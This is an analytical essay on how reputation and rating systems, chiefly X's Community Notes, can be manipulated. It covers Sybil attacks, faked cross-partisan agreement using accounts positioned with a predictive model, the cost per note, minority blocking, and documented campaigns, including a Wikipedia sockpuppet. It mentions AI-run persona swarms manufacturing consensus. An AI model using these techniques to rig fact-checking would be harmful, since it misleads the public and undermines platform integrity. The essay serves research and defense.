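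The cap limits how much one account can affect one note. In the example, it holds the account's 20 bad ratings to the combined weight of 20 ordinary votes. Without it, the account would start its attack with a weight of 200, and the same ratings would together carry the weight of 3,810 ordinary votes. X's system combines long memory with a cap, since all raters above the cut-off count equally.

These results depend on verdicts arriving promptly. If the account casts all 20 bad votes before the first verdict, they all count under each of these rules. Changing how long the system remembers mismatches wouldn't affect votes on pending notes either, because those votes never enter the score.

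### Many accounts with one operator

A cap on each account gives an attacker a reason to run more of them. In a Sybil attack, one operator runs many accounts that pass as separate people. Cheng and Friedman (2005) proved in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* that no symmetric reputation rule can resist this attack when the network of links between accounts is fixed. A rule is symmetric if an account's score depends only on its position in the network. An attacker can copy the whole network using fake accounts, and the copy of the most trusted member then has the same position as the original and gets the same score.

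Other rules do better by measuring trust from a chosen starting point, such as the user who wants advice. One of them, maximum flow, treats trust like water running through pipes from that user to every other account. Water can reach the fake accounts only through the pipes that lead to the attacker, so none of them can receive more than the attacker could alone. But Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, point out that this limits each account's score and not the total. Fifty fake accounts can each have a score close to the attacker's own, and a vote depends on the total. They therefore set a stricter standard, under which the combined gain of any number of fake accounts must stay within a fixed multiple of the work the attacker has really contributed.

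Community Notes doesn't build reputation from links between accounts, so an operator can't inflate a score with fake endorsements. But fifty accounts with good records still have fifty votes. X could limit them as a group by making accounts that depend on the same link share its capacity, but it would first need a network of trust and a starting point that both political sides accept.

Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse (2022), in *MeritRank*, accept that fake accounts will exist and try to limit what those accounts can gain. They tested several ways of reducing reputation on more than 150 weeks of data from MakerDAO, an online organisation that runs a lending system on a blockchain. They found that letting reputation decay over time made the system less resistant to fake accounts, while two other kinds of decay, based on the links between accounts, made it more resistant. Decay over time may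 therefore help someone who runs many accounts, even where it restrains a single account, although MakerDAO's network differs a lot from a pool of note raters.

### The influence limiter

Resnick and Sami, in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, describe a rule that limits damage directly. They introduced this influence limiter in 2007 for recommender systems, which use other people's ratings to predict how much a user will like an item. It works as follows:

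1. The system predicts how much a particular user, the target, will like an item.
2. Someone else rates the item, and the prediction moves. How far it can move depends on that rater's budget of influence, which starts close to zero.
3. The target later rates the item too, and the system checks whether the earlier rating moved the prediction towards the target's opinion or away from it.
4. The rater's budget grows by the improvement or shrinks by the damage.

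The designer chooses n, the number of fake accounts the system should withstand, and c, the most damage they may do in total. Each rater starts with a budget of c/n. No rater can do more damage than its budget allows, so its total harm can exceed its total help by at most c/n, and n fake accounts together can do at most c in net damage. This guarantee doesn't depend on how many raters are honest.

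Suppose we measure prediction errors from 0 to 1 and set c = 1 and n = 1,000, so that each rater starts with a budget of 0.001. Suppose also that each good rating adds 10% to the budget until the budget reaches 1, which gives the rater full influence. This takes 73 good ratings, and each later one adds 0.1. The account with 200 good ratings therefore has a budget of about 13.8. If every bad rating then does the greatest possible damage, the fourteenth uses up the budget, and the last six of the 20 have no effect.

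The limiter makes reputation farming harder because a rater gains reputation only by improving a prediction. On X, a vote that repeats what everyone else has said adds to an account's reputation as long as it comes before the verdict. With the limiter, the same vote adds nothing because it doesn't change the prediction.

However, the guarantee covers only net damage. The attacker in the example did 13.8 units of harm after 13.8 units of help, so the net damage under the theorem was almost zero. If the help went to scam warnings and the harm to election notes, this is value imbalance again, and to prevent it the designer would have to weight errors by importance. The limiter also measures only a rating's immediate effect. Resnick and Sami warn that an attacker could use one rating to mislead later predictions, and that this is easier when the attacker knows the algorithm. X's algorithm is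 public.

The limiter also reduces the influence of honest newcomers. In the example, an honest rater's first 73 ratings count for less than they should, and someone who rates only occasionally may never reach full influence. Protecting against a million fake accounts would raise that number from 73 to 145. In general, the information the limiter discards from each honest rater grows at most in proportion to log(n/c).

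In 2008 Resnick and Sami proved that any system with the same guarantee must, in the worst case, discard information on the order of log(n/c) from every honest rater, because it takes many ratings to distinguish an informed rater from a random guesser. A system that resisted an unlimited number of fake accounts would therefore have to ignore everyone's ratings, so a useful system needs some other barrier to limit the number of fake accounts.

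### When no later outcome settles the question

The limiter only works if the target eventually rates the item too. This is easy for films, because the target can watch the film and rate it. Community Notes has no such independent check. X could use a note's final status as the outcome for the minority of notes that get one, but that status comes from other raters, so budgets would go to those who best predict the crowd. A group of accounts large enough to change the status would also change the standard the system judges them by.

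Questions of value, such as whether an AI model should write satire about a religion, are harder still because no later event will show which raters were right. The limiter's target can be a group of people, so a developer could pick a group and treat its eventual opinion as the outcome. The raters who best predicted that opinion would then gain the most influence, so the choice of group would settle much of the question in advance.

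Paul Christiano's *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (2016) describes a protocol for users who repeatedly decide whether to deal with one another. The protocol limits the harm that each malicious or incompetent user can do, and this guarantee holds for every group of honest users at once, even if their preferences are incompatible. Groups with different preferences can coexist because they can choose different partners. If everyone uses an AI model with the same behaviour norms, opposed groups must share one result, and the guarantee would carry over only if the developer let each group have its own version.

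## Imitating agreement between opposed groups

A bridging algorithm assumes that people who usually disagree are unlikely to share a bias. If they both support a note, their agreement is good evidence that the note is useful, provided they judged it independently. Community Notes does not directly measure independence. Because viewpoint scores come only from past ratings, one operator can supply both sides of an agreement by giving some accounts a conservative's rating history and others a progressive's.

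*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "synthetic consensus" broadly, to describe AI-run personas spreading a message through separate communities until it seems to have support on all sides. Those personas have to persuade people, whereas accounts on a rating system need only a suitable record of ratings and don't have to write anything.

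Selvam and colleagues ran the most detailed test of this attack and presented it at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2026. Four of the seven researchers work on Community Notes for xAI, the AI company that merged with X, and a fifth had been an intern on the team, so X's own staff helped judge both a weakness in their product and the countermeasure they had built. Outsiders can check the attack itself because it uses X's public code and data. The researchers ran everything as a simulation and manipulated no notes on the live site.

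### Positioning and joint support

In the first phase of the attack, each account rates ordinary notes as a person with a chosen viewpoint would, until the algorithm assigns it roughly that viewpoint. In the second, all the accounts rate the target note helpful, which takes coordination but no technical skill.

The positioning phase requires guessing how a person with a given viewpoint would rate a given note. Selvam and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict a note's note score and viewpoint score from its text alone, without the post being corrected or the pages that the note linked to. They trained it on 426,535 notes written up to September 2024 and tested it on 114,976 notes from November 2024 to January 2025, where it was moderately accurate. The scoring formula can then turn these predictions into the rating that someone with the chosen viewpoint would probably give.

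The team simulated 100 accounts with target viewpoints spread evenly from −0.5 to +0.5. Each account rated 100 randomly chosen notes. The team added these 10,000 false ratings, less than 0.01% of the data, to the 126.9 million on record and ran the calculation again. The accounts' viewpoint scores came out between −0.4 and +0.4, so moderately good predictions were enough to place accounts on both sides of the line.

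The penalty on large values probably explains part of the shortfall, because it keeps an account's viewpoint score near zero until there are enough ratings to move it. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) point out in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* that new raters therefore look neutral at first, and that neutral raters have an especially strong effect on the note score.

The earlier note with thirty supporters at +0.5 and three opponents at −0.5 scored 0.20. Suppose an operator adds twelve "helpful" votes to it, with the same penalties as before. How much the score changes depends on the positions of the accounts that cast those votes.

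| Where the twelve accounts sit | Note score afterwards |
|---|---|
| All at +0.4 | 0.23 |
| All at zero | 0.37 |
| Six at −0.4 and six at +0.4 | Just over 0.40 |

The same twelve votes are enough to display the note when they come from both sides, but have almost no effect when they come from only one. Votes from both sides also reduce the note's own viewpoint score from 0.84 to 0.43, within X's limit of 0.5. X's live penalties are heavier on a note with this many ratings, so the operator would need a few more accounts.

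Attackers have long created fake profiles in recommender systems, using their ratings to make the system suggest a product more or less often. A recommender predicts what each person will like, so a fake profile mostly affects the people it resembles. Community Notes computes one score per note for everyone and gives the most credit for support from people who usually rate differently, so the fake accounts have to rate differently from one another.

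Selvam and colleagues note further differences. An attacker of a recommender typically wants to promote or bury one item, while a set of well-placed rating accounts can target many notes. A fake shopper can rate anything in the catalogue, but a rater can only affect notes that are still open. Companies such as Netflix and Amazon also reveal much less about their systems than X does, so their attackers know less.

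### How many extra votes a note needs

Selvam and colleagues next estimated how many extra ratings would push a note past the threshold of 0.40. They used only notes with a status that X had not yet locked. For each note, they repeatedly added whichever single rating would raise the note score most, until the note passed.

The table gives the share of notes that needed fewer than ten extra ratings. The middle column allows only the viewpoints that the simulated accounts had reached, and the right-hand column allows the full range found among real raters.

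| Notes scoring below | Viewpoints from −0.4 to +0.4 | Viewpoints from −1 to +1 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.05 (X's limit for "not helpful") | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.13 (the lowest quarter of notes) | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| 0.24 (the lower half) | 7.0% | 10.7% |
| 0.40 (all notes short of the threshold) | 27.2% | 31.6% |

In the study's headline result, up to 10.7% of notes below the median could pass with fewer than ten added ratings. This assumes accounts with more extreme viewpoints than the simulated accounts reached. For accounts like the simulated ones, the figure is 7.0%.

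A note's existing support strongly affects whether the simulated accounts could promote it. They could promote only 0.5% of notes in the lowest quarter by score and, judging from the table, about 13.5% in the next quarter, where scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.24. They couldn't promote any note below −0.05, so a group of this size can't promote a note that raters have clearly rejected. It can promote one that had a mixed reception or that only one side liked.

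The note score measures agreement rather than accuracy, so even an accurate correction on a divisive subject can score only 0.20. The 7.0% therefore doesn't measure how many false notes an attacker could get displayed, and some of the notes an attacker could promote may have deserved to appear anyway.

The accounts didn't need to be in exactly the right places. When the team moved each one to a random point up to 0.15 from its best position, 99% of notes needed at most one more rating. The true number of ratings needed could be somewhat lower than estimated, because adding the best single rating each time doesn't always find the smallest set that works. The team also gave every false account average leniency, and an attacker who could vary leniency would have more influence.

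### How a "not helpful" vote can raise a score

The same analysis turned up an oddity in the formula. In rare cases, the vote that raises a note's score most is "not helpful".

Suppose ten raters at −0.5 all find a note helpful and nobody else has rated it. The algorithm attributes most of this support to the raters' shared viewpoint, so the fitted line slopes down from left to right and its height at zero, which is the note score, is only 0.28.

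Now a rater at −1 votes "not helpful". If the ten supporters had liked the note because of their viewpoint, someone even further to their side should have liked it more. The vote contradicts that explanation, so the best-fitting line becomes almost flat and its height at zero rises to 0.50. A "helpful" vote from the same rater would have raised it to only about 0.32.

This effect makes some sense, because if a strong partisan dislikes a note that suits their side, its supporters may have had better reasons than loyalty. But a contributor who votes "not helpful" expects to make the note less likely to appear, and Selvam and colleagues call the effect arguably undesirable.

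They also worked out exactly when it occurs. The variance of the existing raters' viewpoints has to be smaller than

x̄(x − x̄) − (1 + 1/N)λ

- x̄ is the average viewpoint of the existing raters.
- x is the viewpoint of the new rater.
- N is the number of existing ratings.
- λ is the penalty on viewpoint scores, 0.03.

In the example, the limit is about 0.22, and the ten raters at the same point have a variance of zero. The first term is positive only if the new rater is further out than the average on the same side.

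An attacker would rarely benefit from this. For an account at −0.4, the most extreme position in the simulation, the limit is at best about 0.01, so the existing raters' viewpoints would have to typically differ from their average by less than 0.1. X's live penalties would also reduce the rise in the example to almost nothing, because they are much heavier on a note with eleven ratings.

### The price of one note and of fifty

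Selvam and colleagues estimate the cost of manipulating a single note as

cost = m + (v × a × p) + (v × c)

- m is the cost of training the model that predicts note scores. They treat it as zero, since processing the text of every note would cost less than $20.
- v is the number of votes needed, typically 5 to 15.
- a is the number of accounts needed for each vote. It is 1 if any account can rate any note, and X has tried to raise it through population sampling.
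- p is the price of keeping an account, about $3 a month.
- c is the cost of casting a vote, about five cents for ten seconds of work at California's minimum wage.

With ten votes, the attack costs $30 for the accounts and 50 cents for the votes, or $30.50 in total. Because the accounts make up nearly all of this, making voting slower or more tedious would add little to the attacker's costs.

The estimate covers only one month per account, although X requires accounts to be six months old. Ten accounts held for six months at $3 a month each cost $180, and the votes bring the total to $180.50. The formula also leaves out the votes from the positioning phase. If each account casts 100 of those by hand, the extra 1,000 votes cost another $50.

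| What the operator pays for | Accounts | Votes | Total | Per note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One note, accounts held for one month | $30 | $0.50 | $30.50 | $30.50 |
| One note, accounts held for six months | $180 | $0.50 | $180.50 | $180.50 |
| The same, with positioning votes by hand | $180 | $50.50 | $230.50 | $230.50 |
| Fifty notes, accounts held for nine months | $270 | $75 | $345 | $6.90 |

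The last row gives the cost when an operator reuses the accounts. After six months of preparation, the same ten accounts spend three months voting on fifty notes, at about $7 a note. A company or political campaign could easily afford any of the sums in the table. A slow attack therefore takes a lot of preparation time but little money, and its cost per note falls the longer the accounts survive.

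The formula assumes that costs rise in proportion to the number of accounts and votes. Selvam and colleagues point out that this may not hold for larger operations, because bulk discounts could make accounts cheaper, while the effort of avoiding detection could make them more expensive. They intended the model to show which costs matter most, and accounts would remain the largest cost even if the prices were somewhat wrong.

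Reusing the accounts also makes them easier to detect. Ten accounts that repeatedly vote together on the same notes form an unusual pattern, which X's correlated-rater detection is designed to find. An operator who retires the accounts after one note avoids this pattern but pays the full $180 or more for every note.

### Safeguards outside the test

The simulation covers only the core calculation, to which X adds other checks. One check recalculates each note's score without the most active 0.1% of raters, and a note that then scores too low must receive more ratings. Selvam and colleagues expect this check to matter once an operator uses the same accounts on a large scale.

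The threshold for being that active seems high. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) analysed 212.9 million ratings by 1.07 million raters and found that the busiest 1% had cast 23.1% of them, an average of about 4,600 each. The accounts in the fifty-note example would have cast 150 each, so they would fall far short of the most active group if X counts activity over an account's whole history.

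Another check requires at least four "helpful" votes from each side of the line, and sometimes more. This blocks notes that only one camp supports. It does little against accounts with false viewpoints, because the operator has already placed them on both sides.

The test also doesn't show that the simulated accounts would have had the reputation of 0.66 that X requires. Meeting both conditions may not be difficult, because the contested notes that reveal a rater's viewpoint mostly stay pending and so don't affect reputation. An account could therefore vote like a partisan on contested notes and like everyone else on easy ones, as many honest contributors presumably do.

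The vote counts leave out the new raters a note attracts once it is displayed. Chuai and colleagues compared the four hours before and after notes appeared and found that the number of ratings immediately rose by 39.3%, and by 89.5% for notes that later lost their status. A note displayed because of ten false votes could therefore lose its status quickly.

However, the new raters don't reliably pick out the bad notes. In the same period, only 7.9% of the ratings came from people whose rating histories were opposed to the note writer's. When Chuai and colleagues removed this group's votes and ran the algorithm again, the scores of notes that had disappeared rose more than those of notes that had stayed up. The group's ratings became more negative after notes were displayed, even when the notes cited high-quality sources. Chuai and colleagues conclude that polarised voting explains the disappearances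 better than poor quality does.

Whether a misleading note gets corrected depends on whom it offends. A note that annoys one political side will probably attract opponents within hours, but one about a small company or an obscure product may offend no particular group, so few people have a reason to vote it down. Even when a note is corrected, readers have already seen it, which may be enough for an attacker who only wanted to influence them during a few busy hours.

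### Would more viewpoint dimensions help?

Because X gives each rater a single viewpoint score, an operator can imitate a disagreement using accounts with only two kinds of rating history. If X gave each rater two scores, accounts that differed on politics but matched on the second dimension would get less credit for agreeing, because the algorithm could attribute some of their joint support to what they had in common. The operator would then have to spread the accounts along both dimensions.

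According to its documentation, X uses one dimension to avoid overfitting, since extra scores might fit chance patterns in the data, and may add more as the data grow. Goyal and colleagues share this concern because a typical rater has rated fewer than 1% of all notes, which leaves little information for estimating a second score. They also cite research finding that a single dimension explains more than 83% of the variation in votes in the US Congress.

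Voting in Congress may be a poor guide to how people rate Community Notes. Andreou and Sirivianos note from earlier research that where parties are strongly polarised, legislators can vote along party lines even if they disagree about several separate things. To test how many viewpoint scores are useful for Community Notes, they hid 2% of the ratings in X's own data and predicted them from the rest. The typical error was 0.377 with no viewpoint scores, 0.309 with one score for each rater and each note, 0.290 with two and 0.289 with three. A second score therefore captures real differences in viewpoint, while a third adds very little.

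In another test, Andreou and Sirivianos estimated raters' positions without using any notes about COVID or Ukraine. Raters' scores on the second dimension still improved predictions of how they rated notes on those two subjects, so the dimension doesn't just reflect a note's topic. The researchers interpret this dimension as trust in institutions, but they had no direct measure of trust, and part of the difference may come from region or language.

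A second score could make manipulation harder or easier, depending on how X used it. Requiring agreement across both dimensions would be stricter than the present rule. If agreement across either one were enough, the rule would be looser, and an attacker could choose whichever disagreement was easier to imitate.

The one-dimensional model may already screen out some of the notes that the stricter rule would. Andreou and Sirivianos looked at notes with at least 100 ratings that hardly divided contributors politically. X had displayed 71.5% of the notes that divided contributors least on the second dimension, but only 11.7% of those that divided them most. The most divisive notes had low note scores whether the researchers fitted one dimension or two, so changing the model would affect them less than one might expect. Some of them may also have been less helpful.

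Neither team tested false agreement on a two-dimensional model. Both scores would still come from past ratings, so an operator could still shape them over time. The operator would need more varied rating histories and probably more accounts, but twenty accounts would cost only about $360 over six months.

Goyal and colleagues propose keeping one dimension and changing how much each rater counts. Their method removes the effect of viewpoint from each person's ratings, then gives more weight to raters whose adjusted ratings closely follow the estimated quality of the notes. In simulated attacks where like-minded groups voted down notes from the other side, the scores of the targeted notes moved 8% to 39% less than under the standard formula.

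Those attacks didn't involve accounts posing as opponents, and the method may be less effective against such accounts. Selvam and colleagues simulated accounts that based their votes partly on each note's predicted quality, so they would probably receive normal weights during the positioning phase. A few false votes on a target would then barely change a weight based on a long record. Goyal and colleagues suggest future work on giving recent votes more weight, and warn that any reputation measure gives attackers a reason to manipulate it.

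## Blocking agreement with a small group

Blocking a contested note is easier than promoting one because a rule that requires both sides to agree gives each side something like a veto. A few genuine partisans are enough, so the attacker doesn't have to fake agreement or give any account a false viewpoint.

Suppose ten raters at −0.5 and ten at +0.5 all find a note helpful. Seven accounts at +0.5 then vote against it. The scores below use the same penalties as the earlier examples.

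| Votes on the note | Note score | Displayed? |
|---|---|---|
| Ten at −0.5 and ten at +0.5, all helpful | 0.574 | Yes |
| Seven accounts at +0.5 add "not helpful" | 0.386 | No |
| Any number of new supporters at −0.5 then join in | At most 0.397 | No |
| Two new supporters at +0.5 join in instead | 0.403 | Yes |

No number of new supporters at −0.5 can raise the note back above the threshold, because everyone on that side already approves of it. After about seventeen, each additional one slightly lowers the score, since the growing imbalance makes viewpoint a better explanation of the ratings. But two more supporters at +0.5 are enough. The attacker therefore needs a large share of one side's raters on a particular note, which may mean only a handful of accounts. On X, the penalties have a stronger effect on a note with so few ratings, so this one would start closer to the threshold and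 fewer hostile votes would push it below.

One side can also block a note by ignoring it. R Street Institute points out that when X's polarisation filter holds back a note with one-sided support, the other side may not have rated it at all, rather than voted against it. X keeps such notes pending instead of rejecting them, in case raters with other views rate them later. An attacker can't make honest people stay away, but has few votes to outweigh on a subject that one side tends to ignore.

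### Contested notes that fail without an attacker

A small group can block agreement even when nobody organises it. In the Los Angeles mayoral election, a claim that votes were rigged against Spencer Pratt rested on two vote-count updates about sixty seconds apart. The first added about 24,000 votes for other candidates and none for Pratt, but across both updates he received 21,870 votes, more than either main rival. In *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, DiResta (2026) counted 60 notes on 29 posts that made the claim. The posts had about 25 million views in total. Of the notes, 51 correctly disputed the claim and eight defended it.

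The accurate notes had plenty of ratings but still didn't appear. A dashboard classified nearly all of them as deadlocked rather than as having too few ratings. DiResta concludes that party-line disagreement can block a basic fact-check. She doesn't allege coordination, and the result can be explained without it, since many people on one side believed that the election was rigged.

Notes on subjects with organised political camps generally reach helpful status less often. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Algorithmic resolution of crowd-sourced moderation on X in polarized settings across countries*, analysed 1.9 million notes. In the United States, 39.0% of notes about scams, fraud and impersonation reached helpful status, compared with 6.0% of notes about presidential candidates and political parties and 5.5% about the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. Of the posts by Kamala Harris's campaign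 that had attracted proposed notes, fewer than 0.1% had a note reach helpful status. For posts by Elon Musk, who owns X, the figure was 3%.

These percentages don't show how many of the failed notes were accurate, and neither does a count by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources. According to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026), NewsGuard found that 93.1% of false claims about the November midterm elections carried no note. A note may be missing because raters blocked it, too few people rated it or nobody wrote one.

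The low success rate of notes about candidates and parties helps an attacker who wants to protect a politician. If 94 of every 100 such notes fail anyway, the attacker only has to block the other six. Outsiders would notice the blocking only if they knew those six would otherwise have succeeded, and the public data can't show that for any single note.

### How many bad raters it takes

To measure blocking, Truong and colleagues added bad raters to their simulations, which had 20,000 notes, 10,750 raters and about 1.84 million ratings. They tuned the raters' behaviour until the mix of "helpful" and "not helpful" votes matched the real mix. Most raters were honest. The bad raters rated poor notes honestly, but when a note deserved to appear, they rated it as an honest rater would rate a poor note.

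In one set of runs, the bad raters acted independently and opposed any note that seemed good enough to display. When they made up about 12% of all raters and always behaved this way, the system displayed none of the notes that deserved it, and every note it did display was one it shouldn't have. When they opposed good notes only about 70% of the time, they had to make up more than 20% of all raters to cause the same result.

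In another set, the bad raters coordinated and opposed only good notes from one side of the viewpoint line. They began to affect the targeted notes when they reached about 5% of all raters, and at about 20% they blocked all the good ones. The share of targeted notes that the algorithm published fell from around 20% to around 1%, while notes from the other side were almost unaffected. A group like this could block corrections of one party's claims while the rest of the system appeared to work normally.

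Coordinated raters needed greater numbers than uncoordinated ones, probably because votes against only one side's notes look like an ordinary political viewpoint. The formula can then attribute some of the opposition to the raters' viewpoint scores, as it is meant to. Viewpoint does not explain opposition to good notes from both sides, so more of that opposition lowers the note scores.

These figures come from a favourable setting, in which honest raters were not polarised and chose notes without regard to side. When Truong and colleagues varied both conditions, the share of coordinated raters needed to block 90% of the good targeted notes ranged from 5% to 19%. Blocking was easier when honest raters were polarised, or when they concentrated on notes from one side, whether their own or the opposing one. X's raters are polarised and choose which notes to rate, so the lower end of the range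 may be closer to real conditions.

The simulated attack blocked good notes, including high-quality ones, without helping bad ones. The percentage of bad notes that were published stayed low throughout, and they made up so much of what appeared only because the good notes were missing. With 25% coordinated bad raters, the targeted notes that still appeared were on average 55% less helpful than the ones that should have appeared.

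### A share of all raters or of one note's raters

Even a small minority of all raters, such as 5% or 20%, is a large group. About 1.3 million people have rated at least one note on X, so an attacker would have to add 325,000 accounts to make up 20% of the total. At $3 a month each, they would cost almost $1 million a month. Few operators could manage that many accounts, and X would have a good chance of noticing them.

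But the simulation spread the bad raters' votes randomly across the notes, which a real group has no reason to do. The average simulated note had 92 ratings, so with 20% bad raters, about 18 came from them. On X, accounts can choose what to rate. If 40 honest people have rated a note, ten accounts that all vote on it supply 20% of its ratings, despite being a negligible share of X's raters. The simulated percentages are therefore a poor guide to how many accounts an attacker would need to block particular notes, but a better guide to the share of each note's votes the attacker would need.

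The simulated bad raters also had viewpoints on both sides of the line, so the test doesn't isolate the one-sided veto. Truong and colleagues judged notes only by the basic conditions for display. Selvam and colleagues list other safeguards X uses besides detecting correlated raters, such as a model that predicts whether a note's status will flip and a waiting period in which newly qualified notes collect more ratings.

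The waiting period may make it harder to fake agreement, because new raters' votes dilute the attacker's. But it may also make it easier to block good notes, because it delays them and gives opponents more time to vote them down before the public sees them.

### Why the reputation filter stops working

X's rater reputation filter is meant to exclude people who keep voting against good notes. In the simulations, when uncoordinated bad raters made up less than about 10% of all raters, the filter removed most of those who misbehaved often. At around 12% it stopped removing them, because they had changed the results it checked their votes against.

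Suppose 100 notes would normally get a verdict, 40 helpful and 60 unhelpful. A bad rater who votes correctly on the unhelpful notes and incorrectly on the helpful ones matches 60 of the 100 verdicts, or 0.60, which is too low for the votes to count. If there are enough bad raters to keep ten of the helpful notes pending, those ten drop out of the calculation. The same rater then matches 60 of 90 verdicts, or 0.67, and the rater's votes count.

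If the group can push the ten notes all the way to "not helpful", its members gain more. Each then has 70 matches out of 100, while an honest rater who supported the ten notes falls from 100 matches to 90. Every bad rater who passes the filter can help block further notes, which improves the records of the other bad raters. This feedback helps explain why the simulated filter failed suddenly once the bad raters reached a certain share.

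A coordinated group has an even easier time. If only 20 of the 40 good notes are targets, each member votes correctly on the other 80 notes and has a reputation of 0.80 before blocking any. In the simulations with coordinated raters, the filter caught many of them when there were few of them, but most of the raters it removed were honest.

The filter's failure can't fully explain the breakdown, however. When Truong and colleagues repeated the simulations without it, the results hardly changed. The hostile votes seem to have been enough to block the notes with or without the filter. A stricter cut-off might therefore do little against a large group, and it would exclude more honest raters. Truong and colleagues suggest trying other filters, such as one that specifically detects raters who undervalue notes that end up published.

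They also suggest that a sudden fall in the number of notes published about one side could be a warning sign. To use it, X would need a way to classify notes by side without relying on the inferred viewpoint scores, which become less accurate during this kind of attack.

### What X's own records show

Researchers can't test such an attack on the live system, but they can remove real raters from the public data and see what changes. Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues did this in *Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes* (2026), using about 184 million ratings made between January 2021 and December 2025. They deleted every rating by the most active raters, reopened the notes that X had locked, and reran X's code.

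Removing the ten most active raters (100 according to the paper's chart) caused 4,587 of the 152,565 displayed notes, or 3.0%, to lose their helpful status. Removing the 10,000 most active caused 15,030 notes to lose it. Those 10,000 are a small share of the 1.3 million raters, but a larger share than the paper suggests, because its percentages of raters appear to be too low by a factor of 100.

Nudo and colleagues arrived at the figure of 4,587 notes by removing all of the ten raters' votes, including the supportive ones. The notes that disappeared had relied, directly or indirectly, on those raters' participation. The result shows what would happen if the ten stopped rating, but it is weak evidence of how many notes they could block by voting against them.

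Two other figures in the study relate more closely to blocking. Without the busiest raters, roughly 2,500 notes not previously displayed gained helpful status, judging from the study's measure of overlap between the sets of displayed notes. Also without these raters, 7,768 of the 111,429 rejected notes (7.0%) lost their "not helpful" status. The busiest raters thus seem to matter more for rejecting notes than for displaying them.

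Some of these changes may have little to do with which raters were removed. Removing the next larger group raised the number of notes that lost helpful status only from 4,587 to 5,527, a smaller increase than one would expect if each of the busiest raters had a large effect. Many of the affected notes were probably so close to the threshold that almost any change in the data would have altered their status, which also makes them the easiest notes for an attacker to block.

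A blocking group could also blend in with the busiest raters. Nudo and colleagues found that about 20% of raters cast 80% of all ratings, and that the most active were also the most politically one-sided. Raters also tended to return to notes on posts by the same authors far more often than chance would predict. If five accounts keep voting to protect one politician, it may therefore be hard to tell whether they are a coordinated group or just five enthusiastic supporters.

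In the data of Chuai and colleagues, the 30.2% of displayed notes that later disappeared are better evidence of the veto. In the hours around display, the surplus of helpful over not helpful votes on these notes rose by 0.50 per quarter of an hour, compared with 0.15 for notes that stayed up. Only the small group of raters opposed to the note writer became more negative, and more so on the notes that disappeared. A note can thus win more new supporters than opponents and still disappear, as in the worked example.

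Chuai and colleagues also found that the odds of disappearing were about 18% higher for notes on political posts than for notes on other subjects. Notes on posts by verified accounts and by accounts with many followers also disappeared more often. This pattern isn't evidence of manipulation either, because ordinary fans and party supporters, as well as organised groups, would have good reason to defend such posts.

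### Two campaigns against notes

Showing manipulation requires evidence that raters acted together. Indicator found such evidence in the 2024 British general election. Five accounts repeatedly defended posts by Rishi Sunak, then the prime minister, and by other accounts tied to the Conservative Party and its candidates. They voted against 97% of the corrective notes on 84 of these posts. They also wrote "No Note Needed" notes, which contributors use to argue that a post isn't misleading, and sometimes posted identical text.

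Notes on the 84 posts lost their helpful status more often than usual. Indicator says the operation may be the first documented case of systematic political manipulation of Community Notes, but doesn't know who ran it. The group failed to remove some notes, and some of its objections were correct.

The identical wording and shared targets are good evidence of coordination, but it is less certain how many notes disappeared because of it. Notes on political posts by prominent people are more likely to disappear anyway, and other Conservative supporters presumably voted against some of the same ones. Five hostile votes could defeat a note near the threshold but would rarely defeat one with broad support, so the group may have done most of its damage to notes that were already close to disappearing.

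This was a sustained campaign, in which the same few accounts returned to one party's posts throughout an election. It wasn't necessarily prepared long in advance, since two of the five accounts were active almost exclusively during the election and look more like campaign accounts than sleepers. The group may not have needed much built-up reputation, because hostile votes on a note already on display usually don't count against the rater.

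The Tow Center's *Get Noted* (CJR, 2025) describes Telegram appeals that worked differently. In March 2025, a note disappeared after an appeal by the channel Shadow of Ezra. The note disputed a claim that Jacqueline Kennedy had used "vitamin B" as a code for methamphetamine in a recorded phone call. The Tow Center doesn't report how many of the channel's subscribers were eligible to rate notes or how many did.

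Each appeal prompted at most a short burst of votes from people who were available. The appeals were frequent, but nothing suggests that the subscribers had built up their rating records for this purpose. The channels' messages were also public, so the Tow Center could find them by searching for the phrase "please rate this community note".

A limit on sudden surges of ratings might have stopped the Telegram subscribers, but it would have missed the British group, whose five members could add at most five votes to any note. Their activity stood out only when Indicator compared their votes across dozens of posts.

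## Long campaigns on record

Nobody knows whether the British group prepared for the election, or for how long. The best-documented long campaigns took place on Wikipedia, which publicly records nearly every edit and the account that made it. Wikipedia editors judge each other by past work, without a formula, and hold open votes to choose administrators, volunteers who can delete pages and block other users. An account can farm reputation there too, but it has to convince people rather than pass a numerical cut-off.

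### Three Wikipedia accounts

In October 2021 an account named Eostrix came within days of becoming a Wikipedia administrator. *Requests for adminship/Eostrix* (2021), the archived page of the vote, records 22,000 edits by the account in two years. It had checked new articles, written a few of its own, and reported vandals and suspicious accounts. Early that year its operator had asked an experienced administrator for a nomination, accepted the advice to gain more experience first, and returned with a longer record. Several voters said one reason they supported Eostrix was that they respected its two nominators, so the account also benefited from the nominators' reputations.

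Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee, an elected panel of volunteers that settles serious disputes, blocked the Eostrix account three days into the vote, when the count was 123 to 1. The committee had concluded that Eostrix was a sockpuppet, an account whose operator hides that they also run, or used to run, another one. The suspected operator was an editor called Icewhiz. Wikipedia's volunteer newspaper, The Signpost (2019), had reported Icewhiz's ban for harassment outside the site. The ban began on 1 October 2019, about two weeks before Eostrix registered.

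*The sockpuppet who ran for adminship and almost succeeded* (Artoria2e5, Bri and colleagues, 2021) quotes an administrator who said the attempt would probably have worked if one committee member hadn't doggedly pursued the case. The committee was not unanimous and released little or no evidence. Icewhiz would neither confirm nor deny a link to Eostrix, and someone claiming to be Eostrix denied it. Members of an outside forum noticed that both accounts wrote "all be it" for "albeit", which suggests a link but is far from proof.

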